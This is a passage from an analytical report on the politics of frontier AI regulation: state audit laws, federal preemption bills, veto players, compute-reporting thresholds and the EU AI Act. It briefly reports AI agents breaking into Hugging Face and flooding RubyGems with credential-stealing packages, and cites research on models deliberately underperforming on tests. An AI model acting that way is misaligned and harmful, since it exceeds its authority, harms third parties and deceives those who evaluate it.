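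In Illinois, though, industry lobbyists themselves had urged legislators to follow California and New York and so create a "de facto" national standard, CNHI reports. Kudon complained that the audits broke an understanding that three states would use the same framework. Copying can therefore explain what the three laws share, but a copied law in Illinois would not have included audits.

Changes in public opinion probably don't explain the audits, since surveys had found large majorities for outside checks since at least 2024, yet California dropped its audit duty in 2025. The best-known AI incident of 2026 doesn't explain them either, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after Pritzker had signed the law. But legislators had heard other warnings. A witness from Secure AI told a Senate committee that three leading developers' own safety evaluations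 had found that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

The developers' positions had changed more visibly. In 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, joined Anthropic in testifying for SB 315, including its audit provisions. Voting for a safety bill is much less risky for legislators when two of the companies it regulates support it.

The companies' preferences may not have changed. A developer that prefers light rules will oppose a strict bill but support one only slightly stricter than it would like, and SB 315 is much milder than SB 1047. OpenAI's earlier preference for federal rules and its support for SB 315 as a step towards a national standard both fit a company that mainly wants one set of rules. But both bills include yearly audits, so if audits were OpenAI's main objection in 2024, it must have changed its mind since.

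States also differ in how much a strict law could hurt their economies. Newsom began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California. If a strict law drove some of them away, the state would lose jobs and tax revenue. Illinois would lose much less, and its residents would benefit from the audits as much as anyone. This could explain why the stricter law came from Illinois, although Utah, which isn't home to the leading developers either, passed no law.

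Jonathan Iwry, who studies AI governance at the University of Pennsylvania, called SB 315 a low baseline and asked whether such laws would lead to stronger ones or become the long-term norm. The setter model gives some reason to expect that they will become the norm. A governor who wants a strictness of 4 will sign a bill as strict as 8 if there is no law, but nothing stricter than 5 if there is already a law at 3. Legislators who accept a mild bill as a first step may therefore find it harder to pass a stricter one later, unless an accident or an election changes what the governor wants.

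## Federal preemption and competition between jurisdictions

California, New York and Illinois can set safety duties for frontier developers only as long as Congress lets them. Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. The effect on strictness depends on whether the federal rule sets a minimum that states can exceed or a maximum.

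### Floors and ceilings

Under a federal floor, a developer faces the stricter of the state and federal rules, while under a federal ceiling it faces only the federal rule. Suppose three states regulate developers at 6, 3 and 0 on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, and Congress then passes a rule at 4. Developers in those states would face rules at 6, 4 and 4 if the federal rule is a floor, and at 4 in all three states if it is a ceiling.

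| | State A | State B | State C | Average | Developer that follows the strictest rule everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Floor at 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4.7 | 6 |
| Ceiling at 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The ceiling raises the average from 3 to 4, and its supporters could truthfully say that it makes the rules stricter in two states out of three. But the last column is probably the better guide to frontier AI. A developer trains a model once and does much of its safety testing before anyone uses it. It can't easily test more carefully for Illinois than for Texas, so it will tend to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere. The ceiling then lowers the strictness the developer faces from 6 to 4.

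If Congress set the ceiling at 8 instead, every developer would face a stricter rule than any state had passed. But states could not pass stricter rules if that one later proved too weak.

A mild federal floor could also weaken future state laws without displacing any, because in the setter model a mild law makes a stricter one harder to pass.

Someone also has to decide which law is stricter, a problem that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. Suppose a federal law requires yearly audits and incident reports within 15 days, while a state law requires reports within 72 hours but no audits. If courts compare the laws one provision at a time, the developer has to meet the 72-hour deadline and undergo the audits, a combination stricter than either law alone. If courts compare the laws as a whole, they may find the state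 law weaker and throw it out, including its 72-hour deadline.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The moratorium would have allowed almost no regulation of AI, since Congress was not offering federal safety rules to replace the state laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

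The vote is good evidence that senators would not defend a ban on state laws when they had to vote on it separately. It is much weaker evidence of how strict they wanted the rules to be. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the moratorium's opponents, and these groups had different reasons. Suppose 40 senators wanted strict AI rules, 35 disliked federal interference with the states on any subject, and 24 didn't want to be on the losing side. All 99 would have voted to remove the moratorium, but a bill requiring audits would start with only 40 of the 60 votes it needs in the Senate.

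The House vote is also weak evidence of support for the moratorium, because members had to accept or reject the whole budget bill. By November 2025, after the moratorium's defeat, Republican lawmakers were looking for another way to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

### Pressure from the executive

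President Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law.

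Such pressure can weaken a law even if the federal government never wins in court, since a state may prefer a milder law to years of litigation and the loss of federal money. Colorado's 2024 act, which mainly covered automated decisions about people, drew lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a version based on notices to the public. EPIC believes the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements, Broadband Breakfast reports. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change. Illinois, in contrast, enacted its audit law almost seven months after the executive order.

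### The three-year freeze

Congress returned to preemption on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes its main provisions). This time, preemption came with federal requirements. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire licensed outside organisations. These organisations would have checked whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Illinois requires only the first check.

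In return, the draft would have displaced for three years every state law aimed specifically at the development of AI models. Laws that apply to everyone and laws on the use of AI would have stayed in force. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it harmful on balance because its preemption was so sweeping. The federal duties mainly concerned catastrophic risk, while the preemption covered state laws on model development of any kind, so states could have lost rules that the draft did not replace.

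On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states asked Congress to remove the freeze, warning that the technology industry would use the provision in court to strike down state measures. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among them. The nearly even split suggests that preemption divides state politicians from federal ones more than it divides the parties. The signers may not have wanted strict rules, since a legislator who opposes audits may still want the power to decide. They were also a self-selected group, making up fewer than 3 per cent of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators.

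Few leading Democrats liked the draft either. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

Industry argues for a single rule mainly on the basis of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends almost entirely on the group's assumption that state laws slow adoption. The estimate also covers all state AI laws, most of which do not concern frontier developers.

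### The FRONTIER Act and its preemption clause

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Section 9(b) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, third-party audits or incident reporting (House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). States keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors and control over their own purchases.

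The word "new" is ambiguous, and the bill doesn't define it. It could mean duties that states adopt after the federal law, which would leave California's law in force, or any duty beyond the federal ones. The sponsors evidently meant the second, because the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

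In several ways the bill is stricter than the laws it would displace:

- **Coverage.** The main duties apply to frontier developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A laboratory that spent $2 billion and earned $100 million would escape the main duties in all three states but not those in the bill.
- **Audits.** All these developers need a yearly compliance audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years also need a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether their safeguards are adequate.
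- **Penalties.** The maximum is $1 million per violation per day. A breach that lasted 30 days could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.
- **Enforcers.** State attorneys general can opt in to receive reports and seek penalties. If ten of them each had an independent 5 per cent chance of catching a breach, the chance that at least one would do so is 40 per cent. In practice the gain would be smaller, since they would all be reading the same reports.

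Other provisions weaken oversight. The responsible official at the Commerce Department may raise the thresholds but not lower them. Licensed verifiers are immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct. This removes one reason to be careful, although a verifier can still lose its licence. The preemption clause has no expiry date, unlike the freeze in the June draft. It also takes effect immediately, while developers have up to a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. During that period, a developer could be subject to neither the state duties nor the federal ones.

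On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws stand. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not published the full text by the end of November.

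### The other federal options

Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill, which remains private. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes its contents and takes the coverage rules from a framework Anthropic published in June. Under those rules, a company would be covered if it trained very large models and met either a revenue test or a spending test. The FRONTIER Act covers only companies that meet both tests, but its thresholds are lower.

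The bills differ most on who can stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can order a model suspended for 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days, and the developer can ask a court to overturn a final order. Under Anthropic's draft, the department has to persuade a federal judge first, so in an emergency the model keeps running while the judge decides.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft bill | White House accord |
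|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers of very large models with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Six companies that signed |
| Outside check | Licensed verifiers | Yearly auditor; licensed verifier for the very largest | Registered evaluators | External auditor |
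| State laws | Displaces laws on model development for three years | Bars state duties in three areas, with no end date | Overrides some laws in the same three areas | No legal effect |

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord in the last column. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that drops its auditor pays no fine and risks only its reputation. The accord could still affect legislation, because in the setter model a president who thinks it already makes developers careful loses less by vetoing a bill.

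Several other proposals would go further than the FRONTIER Act or take a different route. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes them:

- Senator Mark Warner proposes a process, led by the federal standards institute NIST, to test and verify AI models.
- Representative Ted Lieu plans a bill that would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
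- Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.
- Representative Ro Khanna plans to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place.

Warner's proposal comes closest to mandatory evaluation, but its effect would depend on whether a model that failed the tests could still go on sale.

### The lame-duck session and the next Congress

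Congress did not pass a frontier AI law before the election. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked the Speaker in September to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the FRONTIER Act in committee that month, and there was no sign of a vote on it by early December.

The lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress in January, has mostly been about other parts of AI policy. House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Neither measure would require developers to admit auditors. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January lapses, and the sponsors of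 the FRONTIER Act would then have to reintroduce it.

The Republican president will then be able to veto bills passed by the new Democratic majorities. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to join them.

A federal floor may be harder to get past the president than a ceiling. Suppose state laws currently hold national developers to a strictness of 3, Congress wants 8 and the president wants 1. The president would veto a floor above 3 because it makes the rules stricter, and a floor at 3 or below would change nothing. He would prefer a ceiling of 2 to the state laws, but Congress would not. If strictness is the only issue, no bill is better than the state laws for both Congress and the president.

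Suppose the president also values a single national rule and would accept two extra steps of strictness to get one. He would then sign a ceiling as high as 5, which Congress prefers to 3. He would still veto any floor that made the rules stricter, because a floor leaves states free to add their own duties. Trahan's revision would protect strict state laws, but it may also remove what the White House and the industry most wanted from the bill. Her supporters can reply that a ceiling at 5 is a bad bargain if states would soon have reached 6 on their own.

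Some people on each side seem open to dividing responsibility between the federal government and the states. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia said the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states with children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia still plans to bring back his Utah bill, which covers catastrophic risks. Matt Schruers, the head of the computer industry's trade group, said the goal was a harmonised national approach, not preemption for its own sake.

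### Relocation and exported rules

Both Congress and competition with other jurisdictions can constrain a state with strict rules. A developer might move to a more lenient state, and governments that compete for AI companies might weaken their rules to attract them. Whether a developer's threat to move is credible depends on what triggers the state's law.

Suppose complying with a state's law costs a developer $50 million a year, moving out of the state would cost the equivalent of $20 million a year, and customers there bring in $1 billion a year in profit. If the law applies only to developers based in the state, the company moves and saves $30 million a year. If the law applies to every model offered in the state, moving doesn't avoid the compliance cost, and the company would have to give up $1 billion to save $50 million. In a small state where it earned only $30 million, it would withdraw.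 Large markets can therefore impose stricter rules than small ones without driving developers out, provided the rules cover every model offered there.

A large market's rules can also spread beyond its borders. If a separate product for the strict market would cost a company $60 million a year, and following the strict rule everywhere would add only $40 million, the company will follow it everywhere. This is called the "Brussels effect", after the home of the European Union's main institutions. Apple, for example, adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Rules on how a developer tests a model should spread more easily than rules on what a chatbot tells its users, since a company can change the chatbot's behaviour for one country.

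Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold combine these possibilities in one game-theoretic model of governments and companies. In each country, the government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, the government tightens enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and companies decide whether to leave. A country can end up with no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or the exit of some leading companies. In this model, how strict the written rules are matters less than whether the government will respond to evasion with more enforcement.

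The model has four possible outcomes between countries: different national regimes coexist, countries harmonise their rules, one jurisdiction's rules spread to the rest, or rules fragment and companies build separate products. Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation, with some cooperation where it is worthwhile. They doubt that the EU's AI rules will spread as its common charger rule did, and note that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching AI models in Europe. They also warn that companies can play governments off against one another until the rules reflect business interests.

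They wrote while the ten-year moratorium was still before Congress, and treated it as a sign that the United States was siding with its industry. The Senate's vote and the later state laws complicate that interpretation, because the model treats a country as a single player. California, New York and Illinois moved towards similar rules while the federal government tried to stop them.

### Rivalry with China

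Opponents of strict rules often argue that safety duties would slow American companies and let China take the lead. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. If a rival's lead in AI became a lasting military advantage, even a modest delay could do great harm.

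Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, identifies three assumptions behind this argument and disputes each of them.

1. *A lead will last.* Abiri cites figures from early 2025 that show the performance gap between American and Chinese systems falling from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.
2. *Regulation slows innovation a great deal.* He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental rules, where one review found that effects on competitiveness were generally small.
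3. *Speed makes a country safer overall.* He replies that dropping safeguards makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable systems more likely, and that these dangers would not stop at a border.

The first reply is weaker than it seems, because a lead that lasts only months is worth less but can also be lost through a delay of a few months. The disagreement is about whether the lead is worth more than the extra risk. Suppose two countries with strict rules each have a payoff of 3, and a country that abandons its rules alone takes on extra risk that lowers its payoff by 1. If the lead is worth 2, its payoff rises to 4 and the rival has reason to follow. If the lead is worth 0.5, its payoff falls to 2.5, and it should have kept its rules whatever the other country did.

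The argument about a race with China applies to some duties much more than others. A rule that delays every release by three months could affect the race, but a yearly audit that costs a few million dollars or a report after an incident hardly could. The argument also supports having one national rule more than it supports having a lenient one.

### A race among firms

Companies in the same country also race each other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe.

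When the industry's fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms put more of it into speed, and any AGI that arrives is more dangerous. Beyond a critical market size, they race even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. AGI brings the winner 10 if there is no catastrophe, but there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. Winning is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, and losing to a rival is worth −15. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a firm that expects its rivals to continue will try to beat them.

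In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the danger reverses at the same critical size. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI safer in one market and more dangerous in another. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help under some conditions.

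A common audit rule could act as a binding commitment if it made every firm spend more on safety. A state law could bind every firm that sells in that state, and a federal law could bind every American firm, but neither would bind a foreign laboratory that did not sell in the United States.

The model doesn't include voters or legislators, so it can show which policies would help but not whether a majority would choose them. Mergers, for instance, would require people who already distrust AI companies to accept fewer, larger ones.

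## Compute reporting by executive order and by statute

Before Congress debated any of these bills, the federal government required AI developers to report large training runs. President Joe Biden imposed the duty by executive order in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later. The European Union wrote a similar duty into a statute in 2024, and that duty still applies. It has probably lasted in large part because nobody can cancel a statute alone, as a president can cancel an executive order, but the two cases also differ in other ways.

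### Why some rules are hard to undo

In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis explains why some policies are harder to change than others. A policy changes only if every veto player prefers the alternative to the status quo. Adding a veto player can therefore make change harder but never easier. The effect is largest when the new player wants something very different from the others. If policies differ only in strictness, adding a player whose preferred level lies between those of two existing veto players makes no difference.

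Suppose a reporting duty has a strictness of 5, and a new president wants 0. If the duty rests on an executive order, the president can cut it to 0 without Congress. If it rests on a statute, the president needs the House, which wants 1, and a pivotal senator, who wants 4. That senator will accept nothing below 3, because 3 and 5 are equally far from 4. If the senator wanted 5 or more, Congress could not weaken the duty.

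The same obstacles make a statute harder to pass in the first place. Suppose there is no reporting duty, the president and the House both want 5, and the pivotal senator wants 1. The strictest statute the senator will accept is 2, but the president can set the duty at 5 by executive order.

An executive order can be worth issuing even though a later president can revoke it. Suppose a president issues an order at the start of a four-year term, and at the end of each term there is an even chance that the next president revokes it. The order will last eight years on average. A bill that would last 30 years if passed, but has only a 20 per cent chance of passing, would last six years on average.

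### The duty in Executive Order 14110

Biden's order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, very powerful general-purpose models. Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected the training process. They also had to report who held a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and how they protected them from theft. They had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

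The duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Such a cluster would take under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, and about a month at 40 per cent of full speed.

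The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support national defence. Biden therefore needed no new vote in Congress, but the department had to present AI safety as a question of military supply. In the proposed rule, published in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), it argued that the defence industry could not depend on models that were unreliable or easy to hack, so the government needed to see the test results.

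By then the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already used the power once, by sending a compulsory survey to developers in January 2024. The rule would have made reporting routine:

- Each quarter, a company would tell BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it planned for the next six months.
- BIS would send questions about the company's models, security and tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
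- A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

BIS estimated that the rule would cover at most 15 companies and take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours per company. At $200 an hour, each company would spend about $67,000 a year. Even if BIS had underestimated the work tenfold, reporting would have cost only slightly more than the lightest of Brundage and colleagues' audits. It also would not have delayed training, since companies did not have to wait for permission.

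### Who objected

The main trade associations asked for easier terms. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) supported the rule's aim but asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) proposed yearly reports. Both groups thought BIS had underestimated the work involved in reporting and wanted the reports exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

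The software industry's association, SIIA (2024), made similar requests and added some about content. It wanted fewer questions, a consistent method for counting compute, and alignment with the rules the EU was then drafting. It also asked BIS to focus less on whether a company would "pause" development and more on whether it had the right safeguards.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, asked the department to withdraw the rule, which none of the three associations did. It argued that AI was not an emergency and that Biden was misusing the Defense Production Act. The act explicitly allows the government to collect information for industry studies, so this objection is fairly weak against a single survey but stronger against reports that continue indefinitely and include safety test results.

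Some commenters doubted the threshold, and others wanted a stricter rule. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that compute thresholds could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wanted fuller reports, a confidential channel for employees and a register of large collections of chips (Chaudhry, 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*).

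These comments give little reason to think the industry stopped the rule, though companies may have been blunter in private. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, before BIS published the proposal.

### What remains of the American duty

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his new AI policy.

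BIS had not finalised the rule as of November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy. BIS does not seem to have issued a final version or formally withdrawn the proposal since. The proposal probably lapsed, because it existed to carry out an order that was no longer in force.

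Finishing the rule before Trump took office might not have prevented its repeal. An agency usually has to take public comments before repealing a final rule, which slows the process. But the Congressional Review Act lets a new Congress overturn rules from the last months of the previous one by simple majorities, without needing 60 votes in the Senate. Comments on this rule closed in October 2024, so any final version would have come late enough for Congress to do this.

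Developers no longer seem to have a general federal duty to report large training runs. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that neither BIS nor CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, can require reports of AI incidents. A later president could revive the duty Biden imposed as quickly as Trump ended it, provided Congress keeps the relevant parts of the Defense Production Act in force. California, New York and Illinois still use the 10^26 figure from Biden's order in their laws.

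### The European Union's duty

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

The threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses none despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or number of users. Developers of designated models must also test them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

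The EU duty is narrower in one respect than the American one was. Biden's order covered large training runs whether or not the company meant to release the model. The AI Act essentially applies to models on the EU market, and according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, it is less certain that the act covers models still in development or used only inside a company. Those may be a developer's most capable models.

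The duty to report incidents also shows that when rules are durable, their mistakes last too. Legislators wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems with particular uses and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. It covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property, so it may not cover many cyberattacks. The Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that include serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind the courts. OpenAI reported its agents' break-in at Hugging Face to the EU, but not an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal users' credentials. The Institute for Law & AI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference.

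### How the European rules survived the negotiations

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their use, such as hiring or policing. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 persuaded legislators that they also needed rules for the underlying models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version with binding duties on the developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build their products.

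In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy resisted these duties. In a joint paper, they proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, with no penalties at first, and argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. Two promising young developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, also opposed strict rules.

France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country to be able to block a law in the Council, where national governments vote. A law needs the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The three countries have about 47 per cent of the population, more than enough to block a law, but a blocking minority must include at least four countries.

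In December 2023 negotiators agreed on light duties, such as technical documentation, for most general-purpose models and heavier duties for models that pose systemic risk. The threshold of 10^25 probably covered only OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini, so Mistral could avoid the heavier duties for the moment. Developers could demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice. This was close to what the three governments had wanted, although the underlying duties were binding.

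In February 2024 the member states' ambassadors unanimously endorsed the text. Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council gave final approval in May, just over three years after the process began.

### What the Omnibus changed

The EU can still weaken a statute such as the AI Act, but this normally takes a proposal from the Commission, a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council. In 2026 all three agreed on a package of amendments known as the Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the act's duties on high-risk AI systems were due to begin. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the package postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028 and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

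The duties on developers of the largest models, which had applied since August 2025, remained in place. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the 10^25 threshold as in force. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, had asked the EU for a two-year pause that would also have covered the rules for general-purpose models.

The Omnibus therefore only partly supports Tsebelis's theory. Having several veto players did not prevent a long delay to a major part of the act. They may have protected the rules for general-purpose models from delay, but European governments also had less to gain from delaying those rules, because the heaviest duties fell mainly on American companies.

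### The politics of a threshold

Computer science does not establish 10^25 or 10^26 operations as the point at which a model becomes dangerous. The choice of threshold also affects who will have a reason to oppose the law. When BIS published its proposal, it thought 10^26 was above all or virtually all models in use, so thousands of software companies could ignore the rule. Legislators who set a high threshold can likewise tell start-ups that a law does not affect them.

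A high threshold still covers the most powerful opponents, the few companies that Olson would expect to lobby hardest. But they lose some of their most sympathetic allies, because the threshold exempts struggling start-ups, which can win public support more easily than a company that can afford 10^26 operations.

The compromise can also become outdated. As computing gets cheaper, the rules can cover companies that legislators meant to spare, while better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations today, and the amount halves every year. After two years it would take 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold, and after five years it would be below the European one too. The Institute for Law & AI expects models trained with less than 10^26 operations to surpass today's best models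 soon.

A developer can also use more computing power after training, for instance by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari points out that neither the European nor the American threshold counts this, and suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model computes enough when answering. These figures are only illustrative. BIS's definition of training did include fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a model after its main training, so the rule would have covered some later development work.

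Lawmakers could use revenue or capability instead, but each has weaknesses of its own.

| Trigger | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers can estimate it beforehand, and regulators can check it against chips and cloud bills | Efficient models, and models that compute for a long time when answering |
| Revenue | Accountants already measure it, and it spares start-ups | Well-funded laboratories with few sales, and powerful models that earn nothing because only their developer uses them |
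| Capability | It is closest to the danger itself | Abilities that tests fail to reveal |

Developers often run the tests behind a capability trigger and would benefit from a low score, which weakens an approach that looks best in principle. SIIA warned BIS that benchmarks are imperfect and that developers may be able to game them. Mehta cites research in which models deliberately did worse on tests.

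Combining a compute threshold with other triggers helps. The EU uses compute to find the models worth examining and lets the Commission add others based on their capabilities. For California, the Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers covered by the law to report serious incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those below the threshold. Outsiders don't know whether the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in used more than 10^26 operations, but under this proposal the duty to report would not depend on that.

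Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators provide a way to update a compute threshold and to replace compute with another measure. The EU act lets the Commission change the threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects, so the threshold is easier to change than the duty itself. This helps regulators keep up with technology, but a Commission that wanted weaker rules could raise the threshold to 10^26 and free many developers from the heavier duties without a new law.

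### How much the instrument explains

The American case shows how quickly a president can revoke an executive order, but it is less clear how long a statute would have lasted. In January 2025 Republicans held 53 Senate seats, seven short of the 60 normally needed to repeal a statute. A statutory reporting duty would therefore probably have remained law, but Trump's officials could still have stopped asking companies the detailed questions that made the reports useful.

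The EU did not face the same test. No EU leader can revoke rules alone, as a US president can revoke an executive order, and there was no comparable change of leadership, since Ursula von der Leyen remained president of the Commission after the 2024 elections. By December 2026 the EU duty had also applied for only 16 months, slightly longer than Biden's order lasted.

Statutes aren't permanent either, as Colorado showed when its legislature and governor replaced the state's 2024 AI act after only two years.

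Statutes may also last longer than orders partly because of the support that got them passed, which would have helped protect an order too. Presidents tend to use orders when Congress will not act, while a bill needs broad support to become a statute. Comparing orders and statutes with similar support would better separate the effect of that support from the effect of legal form, but there is only one of each for compute reporting. The Defense Production Act has lasted since 1950, while Biden's order under it lasted less than 15 months. This comparison stays within the United States, but the act has had many supporters who care about military supply and have no interest in AI.

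## What happens to strictness after the law is passed

The effect of the laws in California, New York and Illinois now depends largely on people outside the legislature. An attorney general decides whom to investigate, officials decide what to do with an incident report, and in Illinois a private auditor will decide whether a developer has kept its promises. Legislators can still make this work easier or harder, often without amending the statute.

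### Why legislatures delegate and how they keep control

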